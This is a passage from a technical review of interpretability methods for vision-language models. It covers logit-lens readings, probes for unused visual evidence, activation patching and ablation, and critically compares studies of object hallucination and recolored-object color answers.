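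Jiang and colleagues also edited the visual tokens. They subtracted a multiple of the direction for an unwanted object's word from each token that pointed partly in that direction. In LLaVA-1.5, this removed 86.0% of hallucinated objects from captions but only 6.9% of objects that were really there. In InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. They infer that hallucinated objects have a weaker presence in the visual tokens and are easier to remove.

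The edit is better evidence of influence than a lens reading because it changes what the model writes, but it does more than erase the object. Subtracting the token's component along the object's direction once would set that component to zero. In LLaVA-1.5, the edit subtracted 3.5 times the component, which turns a value of +1 into −2.5. The model then receives a signal against the object, so the experiment tests whether the direction can control the caption more than whether the original component was necessary.

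*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) used the lens to challenge a common explanation of hallucination, that the model pays too little attention to the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs. In layers 20–27, it attended to the image about equally when it generated real and hallucinated objects, but the patches it attended to differed. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, those patches decoded to "suit" or "lug". When it wrote "cell phone" for an absent phone, they included a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to anything similar.

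They then masked the most-attended regions of the picture and ran the model again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucination disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread an ambiguous region. In the rest, the hallucination persisted and attention moved to other patches, which often decoded correctly to other objects in the picture. A typical persistent hallucination is a microwave in a description of a kitchen that has none.

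Wang and colleagues interpret this as a strong expectation overriding correct visual evidence. That is plausible, but a patch that decodes to "sink" does not rule out a microwave elsewhere in the image, and no single patch can show that a microwave is absent. Questions about an attribute are a cleaner test, because a traffic light that is red cannot also be green.

### Estimating how often evidence goes unused

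Veikherman and colleagues built such a test from 6,074 photographs with labeled colors, materials and shapes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" and gave the possible answers in the prompt. When a model was wrong, they used a method called VELens to check whether its visual tokens contained evidence for the right answer. They estimated that this evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. How much these estimates mean depends on how VELens decides that evidence is present.

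For each visual token on the object, VELens uses the logit lens to compute the fraction of competing answers that the correct answer outranks, regardless of which word ranks first. There are eleven colors with four spellings each, so "red" has 40 competitors. If the best-ranked spelling of "red" outranks 36 of them, the token scores 0.9, even if "red" is only 900th in the whole vocabulary and a comma is first. VELens averages this score over the object's tokens at each layer. A logistic regression trained on labeled examples then combines the layer averages into a single prediction.

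This works much better than looking for a single high probability. On color in LLaVA, VELens reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence and 0.93 for classifiers trained on the full hidden states. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.) VELens also outperformed both on colors, materials and shapes left out of its training. Since the regression has only one input per layer, it has little room to memorize facts about particular objects.

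A second probe tests whether the model has localized the object. Its best signal was attention from the object's name in the question to the object's patches, with an AUC of 1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen. An error counts as "encoded but unused" only if both probes are positive.

#### The lower bound

The probes can be wrong, so the raw 84.4% could be too high. The lower bound starts from the errors in which the probes find nothing, 15.6% for LLaVA. Some of these are misses, where the evidence is present but the probes fail to detect it. The others are errors where the evidence really is absent. The second group cannot be larger than the total:

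share of errors without evidence × rate at which the probes find nothing when evidence is absent ≤ 15.6%

Dividing by the rate in the middle would give a maximum for the share of errors without evidence. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimate it by adding enough noise to the object in each picture to weaken the evidence, but not enough to hide the correct answer from a person. Their published figures imply that the probes then found nothing in about 69% of LLaVA's errors. Dividing 15.6 by 69 gives at most 22.5% of errors without evidence, so at least 77.5% with it.

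The argument holds only if the probes find nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as they do on the noisy pictures. The researchers reason that noise only partly removes the evidence, so true absence should produce even more blank results. This could fail if the probes respond to spurious cues. Suppose a fire hydrant is too blurred for its color to register, but its shape is clear, and tokens that encode "hydrant" also favor "red". The probe would then detect evidence for "red" that came from the shape. Noise would damage the shape and this misleading cue too, so the noisy pictures could produce more blank results than true absence does.

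The bound is only moderately sensitive to this rate. If the true rate were 50% instead of 69%, at least 69% of LLaVA's errors would still have had evidence. If it were 30%, the minimum would fall to 48%.

The same reasoning also gives an upper bound, using images in which everything except the object is blurred. This bound is not very informative, because the blur hardly changed how often the probes detected evidence.

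### From "a probe finds it" to "the model could have used it"

Even a perfect probe would not show that the rest of the model can use the information it extracts. VELens receives the object's location from a human annotation and averages over only those patches, but the VLM has to find the traffic light by itself, among an average of more than 17 labeled objects per picture. It must then move the color to the answer position using its existing attention heads.

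The estimate also counts only whether the probe accepts the correct answer. If the probe would also accept "green" for a red traffic light, the evidence in the visual tokens was ambiguous, and saying that the model had the answer and failed to use it would be misleading. Comparing the probe's scores for the correct answer and the model's wrong answer on each error would separate ambiguous evidence from clear evidence that the model failed to use.

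In the one test that intervened on the model's computation, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from every text token to the object's patches. At every layer and head, they multiplied these attention weights by about 7.4 and then renormalized. They chose this strength because it made wrong fewer than 5% of the answers that had been correct. The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not.

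The boost helped twice as often where the probes had found evidence to use. This supports the diagnosis, because the boost adds no visual information and only makes existing information more influential. It also fixed 12% of the errors where the probes had found no such evidence. In those cases, either the probes had missed evidence that was there, or the disturbance happened to push the model onto the right option. Even with the object's location supplied, the boost fixed only 25.2% of the "unused evidence" errors, though a better intervention might fix more. For now, the claim that most errors occur despite readable evidence is much better supported than the claim that the models could have used that evidence.

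A useful follow-up would be to take the visual tokens from a failed question and insert them into a run where the model answers correctly. If the model still answered correctly, those tokens would contain the information required for the answer in a form the model can use.

### Training patches to be readable

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki train the model to suit the existing lens rather than looking for a better one. They add a training objective, applied only to the last layer, that raises the lens probability of a word such as "cat" at patches inside a box around the cat and lowers it everywhere else. The resulting maps are far sharper. The ratio of a word's average score inside the object's box to its average over the whole image roughly tripled, while ordinary fine-tuning did not improve it.

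The models' answers improved too. On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, accuracy rose from 90.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.4% in LLaVA-1.5, and from 90.5% to 93.9% in Qwen2.5-VL. On a new set of images, LLaVA's median error in giving the coordinates of an object's center fell from 12.95 to 9.21 pixels. Gains on general visual questions were small, between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points.

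The maps may now be more legible without being more accurate. A visual token's state after the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no layer remains to move information to the answer position. The last layer could therefore, in principle, learn to write "cat" onto the right patches without changing anything the answer depends on. The better scores require changes in earlier layers, so training did more than this. But the new objective also gives the model the locations of objects, which ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions does not. The improvement may come from those locations rather than from making the patches resemble words.

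Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the poor maps of untrained models to visual tokens losing their local content as they mix with text. But in the models they study, the question comes after the image, so it cannot alter the visual tokens. The blurred maps could just as well result from the mismatch with the output vocabulary that Krojer and colleagues describe. In that case, the local content was there before the training made it visible.

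*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers slightly more independent evidence. The researchers kept LLaVA-1.5 frozen and trained a small adapter to refine its visual tokens for rare objects. The training objective rewarded correct answers and small changes to the tokens, and did not involve the logit lens. Patches of a bus nevertheless decoded more clearly to "bus" afterward. This suggests that visual tokens can become more readable as they become more useful, even without training for readability. However, this is a single illustration, and the adapter drew on class embeddings that the researchers had already aligned with text.

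One way to settle the question would be to remove the "cat" direction from the cat's patches in a model before and after lens training, at the middle layers where object information moves to the answer position. If training made the maps more accurate, the removal should change the answer more often in the trained model. If the effect is the same in both, training would mainly have made the patches easier for people to read.

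## Activation patching: swapping internal states between two runs

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. This tests whether later layers respond to what the state contains, which a lens reading does not. With small variations, the method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

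*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the standard experiment as two prompts and three passes through the model. With two pictures of strawberries and one question, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the blue strawberry (the source run) and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a red strawberry (the target run) and record the logit difference, "blue" minus "red".
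3. Run the red strawberry again, but replace one state, such as the answer position's state after layer 20, with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual from there.
4. Compare the new logit difference with those of the two ordinary runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers, positions and components, and the whole procedure for many pairs of pictures.

A patch can replace the whole residual stream at a position or only what one component adds to it. If copying the residual stream after layer 20 turns the answer to "blue", the color had reached that position by then, but may have been there since layer 12. Replacing a single head's output isolates that head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. Path patching is more specific still, because it lets the copied output reach only one chosen later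 component. This can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

Each patch requires another pass through the model. For pairs of prompts that differ in one word, *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* patched every layer at every position from that word onward, in both directions and at four strengths, from a quarter of the difference between the two states to all of it. In its 64-layer model, a pair with 20 such positions would require 10,240 runs. Researchers often use gradients to approximate the results with less compute.

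### Scoring a patch

The restoration score is the share of the gap between the two ordinary runs that the patch closes:

restoration score = (patched difference − target difference) / (source difference − target difference)

Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the target run, +4 in the source run and +1 after the patch. The patch raised the difference by 3, which is half of the 6-point gap between the runs, so the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the source run's logit difference. A negative score means the patch pushed the model away from the source answer, and a score above 1 means it moved the difference past the source run's value.

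When the two runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. Researchers therefore usually keep only pairs that the model answers correctly. In *From Local Evidence*, this left only 15 of 60 image pairs for InternVL3-8B. The results then describe cases the model handles well, which may differ from those where it fails.

The flip rate, a simpler measure, is the share of pairs in which the patch changes the model's top answer. The patch in the example flips the answer because +1 favors "blue". A patch that reached only −0.5 would score 0.25 and leave the answer at "red", so components that each close a quarter of the gap could all have a flip rate of zero. Papers also differ in what they count as a flip. Lietzow and colleagues count any change in the top answer when they patch. In one experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that 96–100% of answers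 changed in some way, but only 60–84% changed from the color shown to the usual color.

Converting logit differences to probabilities stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If "blue" and "red" are the only candidates, logit differences of −2, +1 and +4 correspond to probabilities of 12%, 73% and 98% for "blue". Measured in probabilities, the same patch closes 71% of the gap instead of half. If the target run had started at −8 and the patch had again moved it halfway, to −2, the probability would have risen from 0.03% to 12%, for a score of only 0.12.

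The choice of candidate words can matter even more. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B where a shape was in a picture. They gave the model a noise image and copied in the text tokens' states from a run with the real picture. The restoration score was only 0.08 because the model ranked words such as "center" above the four expected answers. Among those four, the correct position ranked highest in every case.

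The logit difference avoids these problems, but it can mislead when a patch simply disrupts the model and pushes both logits toward the same value. In the example, this would raise the difference from −2 to 0 and give a score of 0.33, even though the patch carried no information about the color blue. Heimersheim and Nanda, who generally prefer this metric, advise checking the two logits separately.

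### Restoring a damaged run and damaging an intact one

In some experiments, one run gives the right answer and the other is damaged. Copying a state from the intact run into the damaged one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying the damaged run's state into the intact run tests whether the original state is necessary for it.

If components add their contributions, as heads A and B did in the invented strawberry model, the restoration score is the same in both directions. The scores differ when components interact. If the answer requires both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but damaging A alone destroys the answer. If either one is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but damaging A alone does nothing.

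Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequences with an invented text-only circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. Restoring a saved output recovers the completion only at the neuron, because the neuron's output already reflects the earlier steps. A search that relied on restoration alone would therefore miss the head.

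When one run has a blue strawberry and the other a red one, both runs are intact. A patch replaces the target run's information with the source run's, so a successful patch shows that the state can move the model from one valid answer to another, but not that the model would fail without that state.

### Two results that hold by construction

Some patches give the same score in every model, whatever it has learned. Replacing the answer position's state after the last layer restores the source answer, with a score of 1, because the model computes its first output token from that state alone. For the same reason, replacing the state at any other position after the last layer scores 0.

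The start of the network imposes similar limits. If two prompts differ in one word and end with the same token, replacing the changed word before the first layer turns the target input into the source input, for a score of 1. Replacing the answer position there scores 0. So as the patch moves deeper, the score for the changed word must fall from 1 to 0, while the score for the answer position must rise from 0 to 1. *From Local Evidence* reports this shift in three VLMs. Since the shift has to happen, the informative part of the result is where in the network it happens and how abruptly.

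The second result is that replacing every position at one layer cannot show which layer decides the answer. In a model like LLaVA, everything after the patched layer depends only on the states at that layer. If those states all come from the source run, the first output token must be the same as in the source run, whether the patch is at layer 3 or layer 30.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran this kind of experiment at a crossover layer found with the logit lens, replacing the states of the full sequence with those from a picture of the object in its normal color. Between 60% and 84% of answers flipped to the usual color, which they took as causal evidence for the chosen layer. But replacing the full sequence should produce the same flips at any layer. The flip rate measures how often the model names the visible color for the altered picture and the usual color for the normal one.

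The guarantee covers only the first output token, because later tokens can still attend to the target run's states in the layers up to the patch. The guarantee also fails if image information enters after the patched layer, as in cross-attention models, unless the experimenter also replaces the image vectors.

### What pictures add to the procedure

Two text prompts can differ by a single word, but an object in an image, such as a strawberry, may cover dozens of visual tokens. Replacing one leaves the others intact, so VLM studies often patch groups of positions. Salazar and colleagues replaced all the image tokens, all the text tokens or just the final token. *From Local Evidence* replaced the visual tokens that overlapped an edited region.

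Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing only the answer position at their chosen layer flipped 0–1% of answers, while replacing only the image tokens produced most or all of the effect of replacing the full sequence. They conclude that visual information is spread across many image tokens. The result also depends on the layer, because patching the answer position is guaranteed to succeed by the last layer. Their result shows that the information had not yet reached that position in a usable form at the layer they tested.

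Patching groups of visual tokens also requires the two image grids to line up, so that token 300, for example, covers the same part of both pictures. Images of different sizes can break this alignment because some models divide larger images into more image patches. *From Local Evidence* used image pairs with equal dimensions and identical preprocessing. For its text pairs, it kept only prompts that had the same length after tokenization and differed at exactly one token. Patching at the answer position avoids most of this alignment work, since every prompt has an answer position.

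Even with aligned grids, a local edit also affects tokens outside the edited region, because the image encoder mixes information between patches. In *From Local Evidence*, the image-editing model also changed pixels outside the intended region in 46 of the 60 image pairs. Either effect could explain why copying only the region's tokens usually fell short of full restoration, even in early layers.

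Where an experimenter can intervene also depends on whether the model puts visual tokens in the same sequence as the text or uses cross-attention. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, finds the strongest effects in LLaVA-1.5's "cross-attention layers", but that model has none. The term presumably refers to ordinary attention layers, whose heads handle both text and image tokens, so the result is weak evidence about where the model combines image and text.

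### Choosing the second input

Patching finds only components whose states differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the text prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian translation locates the components that handle language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall.

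The main options for VLMs have similar consequences:

| Second input | What stays the same | What patching can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the visual tokens | The question | Components that carry any useful visual information | Which visual property they carry |
| A different picture | The question | Components that carry some difference between the pictures | Which difference mattered |
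| A minimal edit, such as a new color | The question and most of the picture | Components that carry the edited property | Components that find the object in the same way in both runs |
| A changed question | The picture | Components that select what to report | Components that process the picture in the same way for both questions |

Lietzow and colleagues chose the last option to find the components that select between the visible and the usual color. They note that this contrast does not isolate the components that read the color from the image, so they also ran a check that changed the picture and kept the question. They suggest crossing both changes in one experiment, which could separate responses to the question and the picture from responses to the conflict between them.

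#### Noise and realistic pairs

Noise is the easiest option because it needs no second picture. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* to build the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. They studied BLIP, an early model with an image encoder, a question encoder that draws on the image through cross-attention, and a decoder that writes the answer. They multiplied all 577 image embeddings by random noise, then restored one state at a time.

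On 200 color questions, restoration had a substantial effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three of the decoder's 12. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the picture until late, or that the last layers may override earlier ones. The second explanation seems likely for the question encoder, because a state restored in an early layer still passes through later layers that draw on the noisy image. Part of the decoder result is guaranteed, because the model predicts the answer from the last layer's output, so restoring that output must restore the answer.

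Noise strength also mattered, with average restoration falling as Palit and colleagues raised the noise factor from 0.1 to 30. They chose a factor of 5 because too little noise made restoration trivial and too much made it impossible.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) replaced noise with semantic image pairs, which are pictures whose labels differ in one element, such as photographs of a puppy and a goat lying on grass, with both animals offered as answers. In BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, noise made only the last MLP layer look important, while the image pairs highlighted earlier layers, especially the middle ones. Pairs made by editing pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion produced patterns similar to those from the photographs.

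The agreement between photographs and edited pictures suggests that the result does not depend on one way of making pairs, but it does not prove that the middle layers are the correct location. Golovanevsky and colleagues rely partly on the match with earlier text-only findings, and nobody has independently established the correct location in these VLMs. The paired photographs can also differ in background, so a patch may carry more than the change from puppy to goat.

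#### How the choices changed results in text models

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) had already documented the problem with noise in text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters. It compared adding noise with swapping a key word for a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Word replacement produced barely any peak, and the one from noise was 2 to 5 times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, word replacement gave sharper results than noise.

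A second task offers a possible explanation. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small uses certain attention heads to find and copy the name "Mary". On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads switched to "John", the correct answer to the new prompt. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

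Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that guide this choice. The restoration score was 1.04 with word replacement but 0.49 with noise. Noise had apparently both removed the information the copying mechanism needed and disrupted the mechanism itself.

The choice of metric also affected which heads patching found. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the correct name's score. After word replacement, the correct name's probability averaged only 3%, so these heads had almost no room to lower it further. Measuring probability revealed only one of them, while measuring the logit difference, which can keep falling, revealed both.

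A third choice was whether to restore one layer or several neighboring layers at once. Restoring several together typically produced peaks at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may work together, or a wider patch may block more of the corrupted information. Either way, the peak reflects the effect of the whole window of layers, not just the middle one.

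Zhang and Nanda recommended using realistic replacements and measuring their effect with the logit difference. Later VLM studies have followed this advice unevenly. Lietzow and colleagues do both. *From Local Evidence* uses realistic pairs but scores the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", and Salazar and colleagues score the ordinary probability of the answer. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of hallucination uses the logit difference but still adds noise, at three times the standard deviation of the visual tokens, enough to reduce the models' performance to chance.

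Two controls are useful with any kind of pair, and Thube applied both. The first copies a run's state back into the same run, which should change nothing, so it can expose errors in the code. The second copies in a state from an unrelated example. If that state has as large an effect as the matched one, the effect probably comes from disturbing the run rather than from the information in the state.

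### Ablation and attention blocking

Ablation tests necessity more directly. It removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with an average over many inputs. The choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit difference for a blue strawberry and 4 for a red one. On the blue strawberry, replacing the head's output with zeros lowers the difference by 6. Replacing it with the average, which adds 5, lowers the difference by only 1, because the average keeps the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on color. Both replacements can also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

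Lietzow and colleagues set the outputs of attention heads and MLP sublayers at the answer position to zero, individually and in groups. Testing groups is important because when one component is removed, backup components can compensate for it. In text-only work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, zeroing a head that normally adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only 3.

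Attention blocking removes a route between positions instead of a component. Before the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the researcher sets the score for each blocked connection to minus infinity:

new score = old score − ∞, for every blocked pair of positions

Blocking a connection sets its attention weight to zero, and the softmax then scales up the remaining weights. If the answer position gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Information can also travel indirectly through positions that remain unblocked. Salazar and colleagues left special formatting tokens unblocked, and suggest that visual information may have passed through them.

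Their object-recognition experiments show that blocking and patching can disagree. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photographs and replaced the text tokens' states at every layer with states from a run on a picture of a different object. The model still named the object in the original photograph in 97% of 61 cases, which suggests that the answer position takes the object's identity directly from the visual tokens. But when they blocked the answer position from attending to those tokens at every layer, accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points.

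The model evidently has a second route, through the text tokens. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise and copied in the text-token states from a run with the real photograph, the model named the correct object 82% of the time. A noise image can therefore make the model rely on a fallback that has little influence when the photograph is intact.

Salazar and colleagues conclude that blocking tests what a model needs, while patching between real pictures tests what it normally uses. The claim about patching is a little too strong. Their patch makes the visual and text tokens disagree, and the answer follows the visual tokens. In an ordinary run, where both indicate the same object, the text tokens might still contribute to the answer.

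## What patching has found, and why the site depends on the comparison

Two studies of recolored objects seem to disagree about where a VLM's color answer is decided, but they compared different pairs of runs and patched at different depths. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching the answer position changed almost no answers, while patching the image tokens changed most of them. Lietzow and colleagues found that patching the answer position worked well in later layers, and traced the effect to a small set of attention heads.

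| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Lietzow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the runs | The picture (recolored or normal) | The question (color here or usual color) |
| What stays the same | The question | The recolored picture |
| Models patched | Nine | Five |
| Positions patched | All, image only, text only, answer position | Answer position |
| Layers patched | One per model | All |
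| Examples per model | 100, whatever the model answered | 73–212, all with correct answers to both questions |

### Swapping the picture

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked ten models for the color of 493 recolored objects. They used the logit lens to find the crossover, where the visible color overtakes the usual one, and then patched 100 pictures per model.

| Model | Average crossover (% of depth) | Visible color ahead at last layer | Flipped by patching all positions | Flipped by patching image tokens |
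|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% | 82% | 83% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 72% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 82% | 60% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% | 78% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 84% | 84% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 68% | 67% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | not run | not run |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 82% | 57% |

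An early crossover did not make a model more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over later than DeepSeek-Janus but favored the visible color more often. Across the seven smaller models, the visible color's lead at the last layer correlated strongly with success (0.85), but this is nearly circular because success here means that the lead is positive. Success barely correlated (0.20) with how far apart a model's internal states were for the recolored and normal pictures, which is a more useful result.

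The lens readings may miss the decision altogether for two models, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next. At their last layer, the visible color ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary, so the answer almost certainly began with another word, such as "The". That would help explain why the lens put the visible color ahead for only 58% of pictures in InternVL2, when a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures started from an accuracy of 83.6%.

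#### What the patches add

The patches copied states from the run on a normal picture into the run on the recolored one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues name layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 18 in Qwen2-VL-7B and layer 19 in InternVL2-8B, each slightly before the model's average crossover.

The 60–84% flip rate from patching all positions is weak evidence for singling out the chosen layers, because a full patch has the same effect on the first output word at any layer. The researchers also report that no answer in the 900 patched runs changed from the usual color to the visible one, and they interpret this as one-way causation. But the inserted states came from pictures of normally colored objects, so they contained nothing that could push the model toward "blue".

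Patching the image and text tokens separately is more informative. Unlike the full patch, a patch of only the image tokens can fail at a middle layer, so its success shows that the image tokens still carry the color at that layer. Patching only the text tokens flipped 0–2% of answers.

The image tokens accounted for at least 97% of the full effect in every model that crossed over at 60% of depth or earlier. In the two that crossed over later, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they accounted for 81% and 70%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute this gap to architecture and note that it disappears in larger models. The depth of the patched layer explains the gap just as well. The larger versions of these two models cross over earlier, so the researchers presumably patched them at a proportionally earlier layer, where less of the color information had left the image tokens.

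#### Steering toward the visible color

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tried to make three models follow the picture more often. They computed the average difference between the states for recolored and normal versions of 200 pictures, and added a multiple of it at every position. On the other 293 pictures, accuracy rose by 1.4 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 3.4 points in both InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They also adjusted selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points.

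These gains come from small numbers of answers. In InternVL2, the 3.4-point gain reflects 16 corrected answers and 6 spoiled ones. The researchers also report only the best of five layers for each model, which probably inflates the gains. In InternVL2, layer 3 worked best, while layers 19 and 26 gave almost no improvement. The direction averages over objects recolored in many different ways, so it cannot represent any particular color. It may instead signal that something about the object is unusual.

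### Keeping the picture and swapping the question

Lietzow and colleagues started with 467 recolored pictures. The five models they tested were 86–96% accurate when the picture matched the requested answer. When asked for the usual color of a recolored object, the models tended to name the color in the picture instead, and accuracy fell to 18–56%.

They kept only pictures for which a model answered one question with the visible color and the other with the usual color. This excludes the many cases in which models fail to ignore a misleading picture.

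At the answer position, most of the rise in the restoration score occurred over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52–76% of the way through the network. The table gives the first layer at which a patch flipped half of the answers in each direction. It also shows the effect of removing the heads whose patches most strongly restored the other run's answer.

| Model | Examples kept | Half flip to visible color | Half flip to usual color | Heads removed | Usual-color answers flipped by removal | Visible-color answers flipped by removal |
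|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | Layer 24 of 36 | Layer 28 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | Layer 18 of 28 | Layer 21 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | Layer 12 of 32 | Layer 31 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | Layer 13 of 26 | Layer 25 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | Layer 31 of 42 | Layer 40 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

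Lietzow and colleagues conclude that following the picture is the default, while answering from stored knowledge requires a few heads to override it. They describe these heads as 2.5–4.8% of the total, but that figure also includes "suppressing" heads. Patching those heads moves the output away from the other run's answer, and removing them had much less effect. The heads in the table make up 1.6–3.8% of the total.

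The percentage is also weak evidence that the mechanism is sparse. The researchers selected heads more than two standard deviations from the average along the main axis of patching effects. That rule selects about 4.6% of any normally distributed data. The ablation is much better evidence, because removing so few heads changed most of the usual-color answers.

#### Why one answer survives

The two flip rates differ partly because of the experiment's design. Suppose the selected heads add 3 to the logit difference, "blue" minus "red", when the question is about the picture, and −5 when it is about the usual color. The rest of the model adds 2 for either question. The total is then +5 for the picture question, so the model answers "blue", and −3 for the usual-color question, so it answers "red". Without the heads, both totals are +2, so only the usual-color answer flips.

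If the removed heads account for the whole difference between the two runs, both runs must end with the same answer, and exactly one of the original answers must change. A high flip rate for one question therefore goes with a low rate for the other. The design does not determine which answer remains, but in these experiments it was nearly always the visible color, which supports the idea of a visual default.

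A check that varied the picture and kept the question complicates this conclusion. Lietzow and colleagues selected heads again using this comparison, and 61% of them had also appeared in the original set. Removing the new set's promoting heads, the counterparts of those in the table, had a different effect:

| Model | Usual-color answers flipped | Visible-color answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
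| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The researchers point out that even 40.6% is well below the 68–96% in the main experiment, and conclude that visual answers are still more robust. But the asymmetry reversed in three of the five models. Visible-color answers also depend on particular heads, which a comparison between questions tends to miss.

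#### Heads that route and heads that write

Most of the selected heads do not seem to write the answer. Lietzow and colleagues took the difference in each head's output between the two questions and projected it into the vocabulary. For a few late heads, the visible color was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. For most others, it almost never appeared there, although removing the whole group changed the answer. The researchers call these other heads routing heads because they appear to control which information later components receive.

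In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads' share of attention on the image was 19–24 percentage points higher when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, it barely changed, possibly because PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the question, so a head can retrieve different information while attending to the same image positions.

The result also extends beyond color. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the experiment with images from WHOOPS!, a collection of scenes that violate common sense. One shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the competing answers are "sand" and "snow". They searched for heads again and found most of the same ones, including 8 of 9 in the smaller Qwen model and all 12 in the larger PaliGemma. Removing the heads from this second search flipped 38–59% of knowledge-based answers and 4–14% of visual ones. However, each model was tested on only 17 to 33 images,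 and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

### Layer and content explain most of the disagreement

The same picture-swapping check shows that the two studies are largely compatible. Patching the answer position still worked when the question was fixed, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had fixed it, and it again worked in the second half of the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues flipped only 0–1% of answers by patching that position, but they tested one layer per model, and that layer came before the point where the visible color usually takes the lead.

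Depth does not fully explain the difference between the two groups' results, however. Both appear to have tested the same version of LLaVA-Next, which crossed over at layer 12.7 on average. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore probably patched it at layer 11 or 12, where they found that patching the answer position had almost no effect. When Lietzow and colleagues patched that position at layer 12, half of the answers flipped to the visible color.

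The inserted states may have contained different information. When the pictures differ, a successful patch has to bring in information about the new color. When the questions differ, it may only have to bring in the instruction to report what is shown, because later layers can then get "blue" from the image tokens. The models also often failed to name the usual color in these conflicts, so their correct answers may have been only slightly more probable than the alternative, and therefore easy to change.

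A different patch could test whether a state contains a color or the instruction to look at the image. A researcher could show the model a green strawberry in the source run and ask for its color, then show it a blue strawberry in the target run and ask what color strawberries usually are. The researcher would then copy the answer position's state from the source run into the target run. An answer of "green" would mean that the state contained the color, while "blue" would mean that it contained the instruction to look.

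### Testing the explanation on safety verdicts

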